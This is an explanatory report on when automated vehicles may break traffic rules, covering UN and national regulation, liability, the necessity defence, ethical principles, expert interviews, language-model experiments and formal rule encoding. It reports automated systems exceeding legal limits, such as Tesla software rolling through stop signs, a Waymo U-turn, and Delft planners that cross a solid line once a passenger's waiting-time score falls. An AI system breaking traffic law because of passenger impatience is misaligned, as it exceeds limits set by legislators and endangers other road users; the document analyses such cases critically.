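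The United Nations adopted worldwide rules in June 2026 as two regulations, because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's certificates, including the EU's members, Britain and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under the other treaty, whose members include the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A country has to write No. 26 into national law before it binds anyone there.

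Both texts require the driving system to comply with traffic law, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. The manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an authority or assessor reviews it. Neither text prescribes a fixed list of tests, but UN News (2026) reported that the evidence on traffic rules has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. A manufacturer that let passengers ask the car to go faster would have to explain in its safety case why the request could not make it exceed the speed limit.

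The regulation was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent governments formal notice of its adoption on 30 July. It will take effect for every country in the treaty that has not objected or opted out, and an official involved expected this in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A working group plans at least two further rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

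### The United States: states police the driving, Washington the vehicle

In the United States, the states write and enforce the rules of the road, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety. NHTSA invited public comment on the UN text in January 2026 in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), but states such as Texas still set their own speed limits.

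State traffic codes place duties on a "driver" or "operator", so legislatures had to decide who that is when nobody is driving. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for the purpose of traffic law, even if the owner is not in the vehicle. It also allows automated vehicles on the roads only if they can comply with traffic law. Arizona treats the system as the driver, but lets police ticket the company that certified the vehicle to the state.

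For years, police in California could not ticket a driverless car for a traffic violation because there was no driver to cite. In September 2025, for example, police in San Bruno watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn at a drink-driving checkpoint but could not write a ticket. A state law, AB 1777, took effect in July 2026 and lets officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants permits for driverless cars.

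Unlike a ticket, the notice carries no fine under the statute. But losing a permit would matter much more to a company with thousands of cars than a fine of a few hundred dollars. In October 2023 the department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and took its driverless cars off California's roads. Officers' notices give the department a record of violations that would otherwise depend on what companies report or bystanders film. How well this works will depend on whether the department acts on a pattern of minor violations or waits for a serious crash.

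The federal regulator, NHTSA, cannot enforce a state's speed limit, but it can make a manufacturer recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and software that breaks traffic law can be such a defect. In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because its driver-assistance software could roll through all-way stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla had designed the software to do this when it detected no pedestrians, cyclists or other moving vehicles nearby. It removed the feature with a software update.

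A larger recall in February 2023, of about 363,000 Teslas, was more relevant to the fastest-route problem. NHTSA sought it partly because the software could respond too little to changes in the speed limit and could fail to account adequately for drivers who set the car to exceed it. The agency thus treated how a car handles a person's request for speed as part of the product's safety, even when the driver is legally in charge. It has since opened investigations into other traffic violations, such as running red lights.

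The agency's power to recall cars for defects does not cover everything a state forbids. A car that drives five miles an hour over the limit on an empty motorway breaks state law, but the agency would have to show an unreasonable risk before it could force a recall. For routine violations, the permit and the police notice matter more.

### When a human is supervising

If a car breaks a traffic rule while using a driver-assistance system, the human driver is responsible. In *State v. Baker* (1977), a Kansas driver caught at 77 mph in a 55 mph zone said that his cruise control had stuck. The appeals court upheld his conviction, reasoning that he had chosen to hand part of the driving to the device and remained responsible for the result.

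Police and prosecutors have applied the same principle to newer systems. In July 2020, officers in Alberta stopped a Tesla travelling at more than 140 km/h, apparently on Autopilot, with both front seats reclined and the occupants seemingly asleep. They charged the driver with speeding, and later with dangerous driving. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Prosecutors charged its driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest and received probation in 2023. A driver who picks Tesla's "Hurry" profile and gets a speeding ticket is in the same legal position as the man in Kansas.

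Level 3 systems complicate this because they let the driver stop watching the road. Under section 1a of the German Road Traffic Act, reprinted in Haufe's *§§ 1–6g*, whoever switches on such a system still counts as the driver. That person must stay alert enough to take over at once when the system prompts it or when conditions obviously no longer suit the system. After a crash, the law presumes that the driver was at fault, but he can avoid liability by proving that he took proper care. A driver who used the system as intended while it sped without warning would have a good argument that he did.

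### When nobody is

When a car has no human driver, responsibility shifts to organisations. In Germany, the keeper is liable for injury and damage without proof of fault. The only general exception is force majeure, which does not normally include a software error. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The technical supervisor is liable only for a culpable breach of duty, which the victim must prove. Victims are therefore compensated without having to identify the software fault, although the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages point out that insurers and manufacturers must still settle how to divide the cost.

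In Britain, each authorised vehicle will have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for making sure that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. If the vehicle commits traffic infractions, regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Where a vehicle has a "user-in-charge", a person in a position to take control, the law protects that person from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself, but not for matters such as insurance.

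These regulatory duties come on top of the ordinary duty of care. In Britain and the United States, someone injured by a speeding automated vehicle can sue for negligence or over a defective product, and the violation is useful evidence. The passenger's request for speed would not be a defence, because the company also owes the duty to the pedestrian, who did not agree to the speeding. Driving at a lawful speed does not always satisfy the duty either. A car that passes a crowd of children on an icy street at the 50 km/h limit may still be driving negligently.

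### Can the passenger be liable?

A passenger who tells an automated vehicle to go "as fast as possible" is very unlikely to be liable for what it does. California's driverless testing regulations define a passenger as someone with no role in operating the vehicle. A passenger may summon it or enter a destination, but does not engage the technology, monitor it or drive. Asking for speed seems much closer to entering a destination than to driving, as long as the car can refuse.

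Passengers in ordinary cars can face legal consequences for how the driver drives. In *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), an English court upheld a car owner's conviction for aiding and abetting driving at a dangerous speed, even though his companion might have been driving. He was sitting beside her, had the right to control the car, and did nothing to slow it down. A passenger who encourages dangerous driving can also lose their own claim for damages. In *Pitts v Hunt* (1991), the Court of Appeal refused damages to a pillion passenger who had encouraged a drunk, unlicensed motorcyclist to ride recklessly.

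These cases are hard to apply to a robotaxi. Aiding and abetting requires someone else to commit the offence, and software cannot commit one. The owner in *Du Cros* was also at fault because he could have stopped the driver, whereas a robotaxi passenger has no authority over the car's speed. Her position would change if a company gave her a control that overrode the limit. If she used it, she would start to look like an operator, and any resulting injury would follow from her choice. A passenger who covers a sensor or tampers with the software to make the car go faster is also doing much more than giving an instruction.

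The passenger's liability depends more on whether she owns the car than on any instruction she gives. If she owns it, she may be held responsible for its violations under the Texas rule, and in Germany she would be liable as its keeper for any damage it caused, even if she had been asleep. In 2021 the German government assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of such vehicles for the foreseeable future, and it wrote its bill for fleets. Private ownership would expose the passenger to claims that now fall on companies.

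### Necessity, and why being late is not enough

The law sometimes excuses people who break a traffic rule to prevent a greater harm. This is called the necessity defence, and its details vary by country.

The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, justifies an offence that a person believes necessary to avoid a harm, if that harm is greater than the one the law was meant to prevent. The defence fails if the legislature has plainly ruled it out, and it is narrower for people who recklessly or negligently got themselves into the situation. Germany's Regulatory Offences Act, which covers most speeding, has a similar test in section 16. There must be a present danger that the person cannot avert in any other way, and the interest protected must substantially outweigh the one harmed. English courts are stricter, since their defence of duress of circumstances requires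 a threat of death or serious injury and a reasonable and proportionate response.

Suppose the airport is 10 km away along a road with a 50 km/h limit. Driving at 80 km/h instead of 50 would cut the trip from 12 minutes to seven and a half, but it would put everyone along the road in greater danger, and they gain nothing from the passenger's flight. The money lost on a missed flight would hardly outweigh a risk to other people's lives, even though German law counts property among the interests that a person may protect. The passenger also usually had a lawful alternative, such as leaving earlier or taking the next flight.

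Lateness also doesn't excuse speeding when the passenger is not to blame for being late, because whoever set the limit at 50 rather than 30 had already weighed people's wish to arrive sooner against the danger of higher speeds. If lateness were an excuse, drivers could overrule that decision whenever they were in a hurry. Emergencies are different because the limit was not set with them in mind.

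In *R v Martin* (1989), an English case close to that of the late passenger, a man drove his stepson to work while disqualified, after the boy overslept and risked losing his job. The man's wife, who had attempted suicide before, had threatened to kill herself if he refused. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because the jury should have considered his defence of duress of circumstances. That defence was available because of the threat to his wife's life, and the stepson's lateness alone would not have been enough.

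A passenger's heart attack is serious enough for the defence, but the defence still depends on whether a lawful alternative would have worked. An automated vehicle can call an ambulance, which may legally exceed the speed limit and carries people who can treat the passenger, or it can drive lawfully to a hospital while the operator alerts the staff. In a remote area, speeding may be the only way to save the passenger, but the car would have difficulty confirming that the emergency was real. If claiming an emergency always let the car speed, some passengers would falsely claim one when they were late for a flight.

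The necessity defence also fits software awkwardly because it is meant for a person who had to choose in a crisis. An engineer who programs a car to exceed the limit in certain conditions makes that choice months earlier, for thousands of vehicles. Regulators therefore have to write any exceptions into the rules in advance. Germany did so by requiring the supervisor's approval, and Britain's Law Commissions consulted on whether a car should ever be allowed to mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through pedestrians. California's 2018 deployment rules require manufacturers to certify that their vehicles are designed to obey the Vehicle Code except when breaking it is necessary for the safety of the occupants or other road users.

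## When is it right for an automated vehicle to break a traffic rule?

California lets a car break the Vehicle Code when safety requires it, but somebody still has to decide which situations qualify. Few people would object to a car crossing a solid line to avoid a crash with a drifting lorry. People disagree more about everyday situations, because obeying the rule takes time and patience but nobody is in immediate danger.

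Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology examine one such case in detail in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. A passenger is on the way to an important meeting when the car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The road has a double yellow centre line, which vehicles may not cross. The oncoming lane is empty at the moment, but the car cannot detect a safe place to pass.

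In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) trace the case to a video of a Tesla that followed a cyclist for a long time on a similar road. In their version, the cyclist rides at 13 km/h and the speed limit is 50 km/h. Behind the cyclist, the car takes 4.6 minutes to travel a kilometre instead of 1.2, so the passenger loses more than three minutes per kilometre.

### Waiting behind the cyclist

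Under strict compliance, the car follows the cyclist until the line ends or the cyclist turns off.

One argument for this policy is that other people can plan around a car that always obeys the rules. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, warn that if people expect automated vehicles to stop at every red light, one that doesn't stop could surprise them. But people also base their expectations on how humans drive, so compliance makes a car predictable only where most human drivers comply too. Reed and colleagues cite Noah Goodall's finding that automated vehicles were hit from behind 4.8 times as often as human-driven ones. Goodall suspects this is partly because of how automated vehicles stop, or stay stopped, at junctions. A driver behind the waiting car may likewise expect it to pull out round the cyclist.

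Another argument is equal treatment. PACTS, a British road-safety body, objected that it would be inequitable to let automated vehicles do things that are illegal for human drivers, according to an analysis of consultation responses that the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales published in 2019. Human drivers escape punishment for most minor violations because nobody sees them, whereas an automated vehicle records its own speed and position, so every violation leaves evidence. Strict compliance therefore holds the car to a higher standard than most drivers meet. But legislators chose that standard, and human drivers don't gain a right to break the rules because enforcement is weak, so a company can't claim such a right for its cars.

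The choice is also repeated across a fleet. Suppose that 10,000 cars each cross a solid line to pass one cyclist a day, and that the software wrongly judges the road to be clear once in 100,000 attempts. The fleet would make that mistake about 37 times a year. Human drivers who overtook as often and misjudged as rarely would make as many mistakes, so repetition alone is not a reason to wait. But a software flaw can make every car in a fleet misjudge the same bend, and a single company decides when its cars may cross a solid line throughout a city. If the cars waited instead, the fleet would hold up traffic behind 10,000 cyclists a day.

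I find a fourth argument more persuasive.

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that when automated cars obey the traffic code, a change to the code immediately changes how they drive. Legislators have no such control over human drivers, who may ignore the new rule. If a developer thinks a rule restricts mobility without improving safety, D'Amato and colleagues want the developer to raise this publicly with regulators instead of choosing which laws its cars will follow.

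One expert interviewed by Suryana and colleagues said that British law lets drivers overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. In the cyclist case, the cyclist is doing 13 km/h (8 mph), so in Britain the car could pass lawfully once the road was clear. A legislature elsewhere could adopt the same exception, which would then apply to human drivers too. Germany's procedure for asking a remote supervisor would probably not help, because it covers cars that cannot continue lawfully, and this one can continue behind the cyclist at 13 km/h.

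### Comparing the risks

Reed and colleagues think strict compliance with traffic rules will sometimes make the roads less safe. They would have the car estimate the risks of obeying and breaking a rule, then break it if that is less dangerous. They admit that this is "far from trivial".

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that following the cyclist to the next junction carries a 1 in 2 million chance of serious injury, because an impatient driver behind may try to pass both of them. The car estimates the chance at 1 in 3 million if it overtakes, so it crosses the line. But if vehicles come round the next bend more often than it assumed, and the true risk of overtaking is 1 in 1 million, it has doubled the risk by breaking the rule. Experience would not correct the error quickly, because the fleet of 10,000 cars would see between one and four such injuries a year, too few to tell the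 two overtaking figures apart with any confidence.

According to Reed and colleagues, engineers can't avoid the problem by writing a rule for every situation, because there are too many. If they train the car on examples instead, the data will never cover every kind of crash, because crashes are rare. The car also wouldn't learn why a given exception was right, so it couldn't apply the reason to a new case or explain its decision to a court.

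Reed and colleagues therefore want governments to define an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores the car's possible behaviour according to values that the public has helped to choose. When the car chooses a speed, for example, the formula might take into account the collision risk, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. Manufacturers could give their cars different driving styles within the formula's limits, but passengers could not change it. Reed and colleagues would put safety ahead of comfort and travel time. When they presented this view at a European conference on automated driving in 2021, everyone who answered an online poll agreed, but the audience were specialists, whose views may differ from those of the general public.

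A goal function would make the trade-offs explicit, but somebody would still have to make them. In the cyclist case, they would have to decide how much a minute's delay to a queue of drivers counts against a tiny added risk to an oncoming motorcyclist. If safety always comes first, the delay matters only when overtaking is at least as safe as waiting, so the car still has to compare two very small probabilities. Reed and colleagues also predicted that widespread use of automated vehicles would be unrealistic without goal functions. That prediction looks too strong, because Waymo's cars have since driven more than 200 million miles without a government-defined goal function.

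### Breaking a rule only to avoid a collision

D'Amato and colleagues allow far fewer exceptions. Their principles grew out of work by Chris Gerdes, a Stanford University engineer, with collaborators at Ford, whose corporate policy is to always follow the law. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes said the team began by asking whether that policy should apply to automated driving, and when, if ever, breaking traffic law would be ethical.

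The principles start from the duty of care. The car owes this duty to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. It may set aside a traffic rule only under four conditions:

- A collision is imminent.
- The car has no lawful way to avoid it.
- The car predicts that obeying the rule would do more harm.
- Breaking the rule does not breach the duty of care to anyone else.

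An automated vehicle must generally obey every explicit traffic rule, including speed limits. Where a rule calls for judgement, the car may choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving if the risk is reasonable. For example, if the law allows drivers to cross the centre line to avoid an obstruction, the car may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction.

D'Amato and colleagues define "imminent" using two zones around the car. The duty-of-care envelope is the smallest distance from another road user that still counts as careful driving, and it varies with speed, weather and the type of road user. The collision envelope is the car's own outline plus a margin for sensor error. A collision is imminent only when the planner predicts that someone or something will enter the collision envelope, not just the duty-of-care envelope.

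A car that follows the cyclist at a safe distance therefore has to wait, however long the double line continues. If the cyclist suddenly swerves or falls in front of it and braking will not prevent a collision, the car may cross the line, as long as it does not endanger an oncoming vehicle. Its planned trajectory must also end with the car back within the rules or in a minimal risk condition. If a vehicle is coming the other way, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it may still hit the cyclist.

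These principles are easier to test than a comparison of all risks, because they depend mainly on distances and predicted paths over a few seconds. They also give no weight to the passenger's meeting. But they ignore dangers that build up slowly, such as drivers growing impatient behind the cyclist. They also seem to forbid some exceptions that many people would support. If an ambulance is stuck behind the car, no collision is imminent, yet a patient could die because the car will not move onto the pavement.

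### Pavements, speed limits and crowds

The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, raised the ambulance case in a consultation launched in 2018. They asked whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit within tolerances, or edge through pedestrians. These were sample questions to explore when cars should depart from road rules in general. The consultation drew 178 responses from companies, public bodies, charities and individuals. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not measure public opinion.

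56% of respondents accepted mounting the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass and 52% accepted it to avoid an accident, according to Highways Magazine's *Driverless car consultation sparks debate*. About a third accepted it to keep traffic moving. British law already allows driving on footpaths to save life, fight a fire or deal with a similar emergency, although the Highway Code advises drivers not to mount the kerb for an emergency vehicle.

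The Law Commissions also asked whether developers could program a car never to mount the pavement. Supporters of a ban wanted pedestrians to know that vehicles would stay off their space. Transport for London replied that cars should be able to make judgement calls in unusual situations, as human drivers can. Volvo suggested that the pavement should be part of a car's operational design domain only if the car can handle the conflicts that arise there. This is sensible, because a car that cannot reliably detect a child or a wheelchair user on the pavement should not drive there for any reason. Speed also matters, because creeping onto an empty pavement to let an ambulance pass is much less risky than hitting the kerb at 50 km/h, which could burst a tyre or send the car out of control.

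The Metropolitan Police Service wanted the car to always obey the law, with any exception left to the person in charge of it. But a robotaxi may have nobody on board who can drive.

About half of the 123 respondents said that automated vehicles should never speed, and about half would allow it in some circumstances. The tolerance under discussion, 10% plus 2 mph above the limit (35 mph in a 30 mph zone), came from police guidance on enforcement. The Crown Prosecution Service pointed out that such a tolerance concerns enforcement and does not permit anyone to drive above the limit. Transport Systems Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre, feared that manufacturers would compete on speed until the tolerance became the new limit.

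Motorists were more willing to allow speeding. The RAC, a motoring organisation, polled 2,201 of them about letting an automated vehicle exceed the limit within the tolerance. For safety reasons, 85% would allow it, compared with 75% to avoid braking sharply at the start of a lower limit and 68% to maintain traffic flow. The last reason raises the separate question of whether a car should match the speed of surrounding traffic.

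Amey, an infrastructure company, gave an example of speeding for safety. A car is overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway when a broken-down lorry appears ahead in its lane, and the car may have to speed up to get past the moving lorry in time. PACTS answered such arguments by saying the car should avoid getting into these situations. The car could usually also brake and drop back behind the moving lorry. If it had no room to brake, the principles of D'Amato and colleagues would allow it to speed, so this example does not require a general tolerance for speeding.

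Nobody in the consultation wanted cars to go much faster than the limit on ordinary roads. The International Underwriting Association, which represents insurers, accepted speeding up to finish overtaking safely but ruled out exceeding the limit at a user's request.

Respondents reacted most strongly to the question of whether a car could ever edge forward through pedestrians if this might injure someone who did not move. Of 125 respondents, about 60 were strongly opposed and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with restrictions. Opponents worried especially about people who are blind, deaf or unable to move away quickly.

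Charles Fox, who studies interactions between pedestrians and automated vehicles, used game theory to argue that a car needs a small but credible chance of hitting people or imposing some other penalty on them. If people know that it will always give way, he argued, they will keep stepping in front of it and it will never get anywhere. The possibility of other penalties weakens the case for risking injury, because the car could use a horn, a recorded warning or even a spray of water, which some respondents suggested. Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately allowing contact, which it thought would probably never be acceptable. A car can edge forward and still stop before it touches anyone.

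### What experts said about the cyclist

The consultation included no question about the cyclist and the solid line. The best evidence on that case comes from Suryana and colleagues, who interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. All but one worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. Suryana's team found them through their own networks and referrals.

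The experts first answered open questions about what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. They then watched a clip of the cyclist case, predicted what would happen next and explained why. Suryana and colleagues sorted the reasons into 13 categories, including safety, compliance with rules, efficiency and comfort. They also separated what the experts thought the car would do from what they thought it should do.

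Only one expert, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said explicitly that the car should stay behind the cyclist, while at least six said it should overtake. They argued that waiting would disrupt traffic, create risks of its own, make the cyclist uncomfortable or turn the public against automated vehicles. They treated safety as non-negotiable but thought that traffic law, though important, did not always have to be followed.

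The experts mentioned the passenger's meeting mainly when predicting what people would do. Several expected a person who was running late to take the wheel and overtake, but those who thought the car itself should overtake mostly cited traffic flow, safety and comfort. So the study does not establish how much the passenger's punctuality should count. Suryana and colleagues also asked the experts to rank the wishes of the passenger, the cyclist and the road policymaker, but left the analysis of those answers for later work.

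Under the policy derived from the interviews, the car obeys the law by default but may depart from it for comfort, efficiency or the environment, provided that safety is fully maintained. That condition is hard to meet in this scenario, because the lines are there for safety, the car can see no safe passing zone, and a lane that is empty now may not be empty in five seconds. The experts who favoured overtaking had to assume that the car could judge whether it was safe better than the people who painted the line.

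In *CARE-Drive*, the Delft team tested the case on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using simulated images and a description of the scene. Without further guidance, the models stayed behind the cyclist in every run. The team then added the 13 categories of reasons and told the models to put physical safety first and weigh the rest. The largest model overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when it was also told to reason step by step. The researchers counted overtaking as the correct answer because, they said, most experts had recommended it, but the interview questions had asked for predictions rather than recommendations.

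They next added an oncoming car and varied the details. Telling the model that the passenger was in a hurry made it less likely to overtake, the opposite of what the team had expected. In the baseline case, the estimated probability fell from 12.4% to 5.6%. A vehicle waiting behind raised it to 34.9%. The model's caution under urgency may not reflect good judgement, because its choice also depended on how much it wrote. With the oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, it overtook in 93% of runs when it could explain itself at length and in none when it had to be brief. The long answers took about 20 seconds, by which time the gap would have closed.

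Other Delft planners give waiting time a direct role. The one in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) follows the cyclist for about 11 seconds in simulation, then crosses into the other lane because its score for the driver's time has fallen below a threshold, even though the road has become no safer. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, give each party's reasons an adjustable weight. Both designs treat the solid line as a soft constraint, so a passenger's impatience can help lead the vehicle to break the rule.

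### A medical emergency

A passenger who is having a heart attack has a much better reason to ask for speed than one who is late for a meeting, because their life is in danger. The instruction is only evidence of that danger, so a passenger who has collapsed and cannot speak has the same claim to a faster trip.

Courts have accepted medical emergencies as a reason for human drivers to break traffic rules. D'Amato and colleagues cite *People v. Morris* (1987), a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, in which the judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". They also cite Dutch case law that allows drivers to run a red light to take an injured person to hospital. Yet the principles they derive from the law cover fewer kinds of harm. They allow exceptions only for an imminent collision, so an automated vehicle could not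 break a traffic rule to get someone to hospital.

Any exception for emergencies needs a way to deal with false claims. Suppose that one ride in 10,000 involves a genuine emergency, and that one passenger in 500 would falsely claim one to make the car go faster. False claims would then outnumber real ones by 20 to 1, and a car that sped up for every claim would usually be doing so for someone who was just late. A remote operator could speak to the passenger and look through a cabin camera, and the company could ban or report people who lied. These checks would deter many false claims, but an operator cannot diagnose a heart attack over video, because panic or severe indigestion can look much the same.

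Even when the emergency is real, speeding may save little time. If the hospital is 5 km away, driving at 80 km/h instead of 50 saves just over two minutes on a clear road, and less with traffic lights and queues. Calling an ambulance, or arranging to meet one on the way, may get the passenger treated sooner.

Speeding also transfers some of the danger to people outside the car, who have no say in it. An ambulance warns them with a siren and flashing lights, and its driver is trained for the task. A robotaxi doing 80 in a 50 zone looks like any other car until it is too close. Under the duty-of-care principle, the passenger's need would not justify putting a pedestrian at unreasonable risk, and it is difficult to see how a speeding car could avoid doing so in a busy town.

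The case for speeding is strongest on an empty rural road far from help. If the hospital is 60 km away and the limit is 80 km/h, driving at 100 saves nine minutes, and there may be hardly anyone nearby to endanger. A reasonable policy would let a remote operator authorise the higher speed after speaking to the passenger and the emergency services, provided the developer had tested the car at that speed and the road ahead was clear. The car would return to the limit before villages and junctions, and the company would have to report every use of the higher speed to the regulator.

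## How are traffic rules and their order of priority written into software?

Before a planner can use a policy such as "cross the solid line only to avoid a crash", engineers have to express it mathematically. They have to define each rule precisely enough for software to check whether a trajectory breaks it, and rank the rules by priority so that the planner can choose when it cannot satisfy them all.

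### From legal wording to a formula

Legislators write many traffic rules for people who can use their judgement. The Iowa Code's *Following too closely* forbids drivers to follow another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", given the vehicles' speed, the traffic and the condition of the highway. The wording in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* is almost identical, and neither rule contains a number. The German equivalent is more helpful because it gives the purpose of the gap, which must generally be large enough for the driver to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly.

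In a project described in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), legal experts defined each important term in the German rule. They defined a "large enough" distance using the stopping distance, which depends on speed, braking distance and reaction time, all of which a computer can calculate. "Generally" was harder to define because it allows exceptions, such as when cars set off after waiting in traffic. The team therefore wrote one version of the rule that detects clear compliance and another that detects clear violations. To count as a clear violation, a case must, among other things, involve no vehicle that belongs to a convoy and a speed above 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Cases that meet neither test remain undecided.

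Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, give a general method for translating traffic rules into software. They split each rule into a premise, which states when it applies, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must then do. They then add exceptions found elsewhere in the law to the premise. Germany's ban on overtaking on the right, for example, has exceptions for acceleration lanes, dense traffic and most multi-lane roads in towns, so its premise includes "not in an acceleration lane" and "not in dense traffic". Finally, they break the premise and conclusion down into labels that software can check.

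Some of those labels need numbers that aren't in the law. Esterle and colleagues found no official figure for dense traffic that a car could use, so they chose eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. For the rule that an overtaking driver must be "substantially" faster than the other vehicle, they took 10 km/h from a court ruling about lorries and applied it to cars. They also found two rules in conflict. Traffic on a motorway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let others merge in turn, and the traffic code does not make either rule an exception to the other. Engineers often have to make choices like these, which affect how a car drives as much as the legal text does.

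The result is usually a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must be true at different times. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, write the German distance rule essentially like this:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{ahead}(o,c)\rightarrow \text{safe gap}(c,o)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the self-driving car and $o$ is another vehicle. $\text{ahead}(o,c)$ is true when the other vehicle is in front of the car, and $\text{safe gap}(c,o)$ is true when they are farther apart than a calculated minimum. The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too". $\mathbf{G}$, for "globally", means that the rule must hold at every moment of the trajectory. Other symbols express "eventually" and "until", for rules about sequences. For example, overtaking on the right means being behind a vehicle until you are to its right, and staying there until you are in front.

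Once a rule is in this form, software can check any recorded or planned drive against it. Esterle and colleagues checked recordings of human drivers in merging traffic and found that German drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time and Chinese drivers about 4%. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. Some of these apparent violations may result from errors in the formulas, and the team left checking for false alarms to later work.

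### Calculating a safe distance

The best-known formula for the minimum gap belongs to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model published by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. They accept that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it. Their model therefore aims for a car that never causes one. It interprets the duty of care through five rules:

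- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not take the right of way when others have not given it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}\right]_+$$

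where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula describes a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as $a_{\text{front}}$. The rear car takes a response time $\rho$ to react, during which it may still be accelerating at up to $a_{\text{accel}}$, and then brakes at $a_{\text{brake}}$ or harder until it stops. The first two terms are the distance it covers before reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. The $+$ sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

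Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, possible acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. The first three terms are 6.9, 0.3 and 18.5 metres, and subtracting the fourth, 12.1 metres, gives a minimum distance of 13.6 metres, about one second of travel. A hurried passenger's car approaching at 80 km/h behind a vehicle doing 50 km/h would need 44 metres.

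The required distance depends heavily on the assumptions. With a response time of one second, it rises from 13.6 metres to 23.9. Lin and colleagues use a formula without the acceleration terms, which gives 11.0 metres with the same numbers. If the car assumed that the vehicle ahead could stop instantly, it would need 25.7 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that such extreme caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set these values, because each one determines what a driver may assume about other people.

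When the gap becomes too small, the model allows the car the response time to react, then requires it to brake at $a_{\text{brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than $a_{\text{front}}$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a later formal verification of the model, has separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and cars approaching head-on. These proofs cover the planner's decisions, so they do not rule out a crash if the sensors miss the vehicle ahead, or if the car brakes badly on ice because its software assumed a dry road.

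### Rulebooks

A formula like this shows whether a trajectory keeps one rule, but the planner also needs a way to choose when keeping one rule means breaking another. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) propose rulebooks, which they used in the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a subsidiary of the car-parts supplier Aptiv. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function $r$ that gives every possible outcome $x$ a score $r(x)$, which is zero if the outcome complies fully and increases with the severity of the violation.

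The score has to be chosen carefully. Censi and colleagues discuss a 45 km/h speed limit. If any speeding scores 1, a car that has to break the limit has no reason to choose 46 km/h over 90. They suggest scoring the number of seconds spent above the limit instead, but then five seconds at 90 km/h would count as a smaller violation than ten seconds at 50. They also suggest multiplying the seconds by the highest excess speed. This gives 225 for five seconds at 90 and 50 for ten seconds at 50, so the car would choose ten seconds at 50.

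The order of priority then determines which outcome is better. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more badly than $y$, there is a higher-priority rule that $x$ breaks less badly:

$$r(x)>r(y)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{there is a rule } r' \text{ above } r \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y)$$

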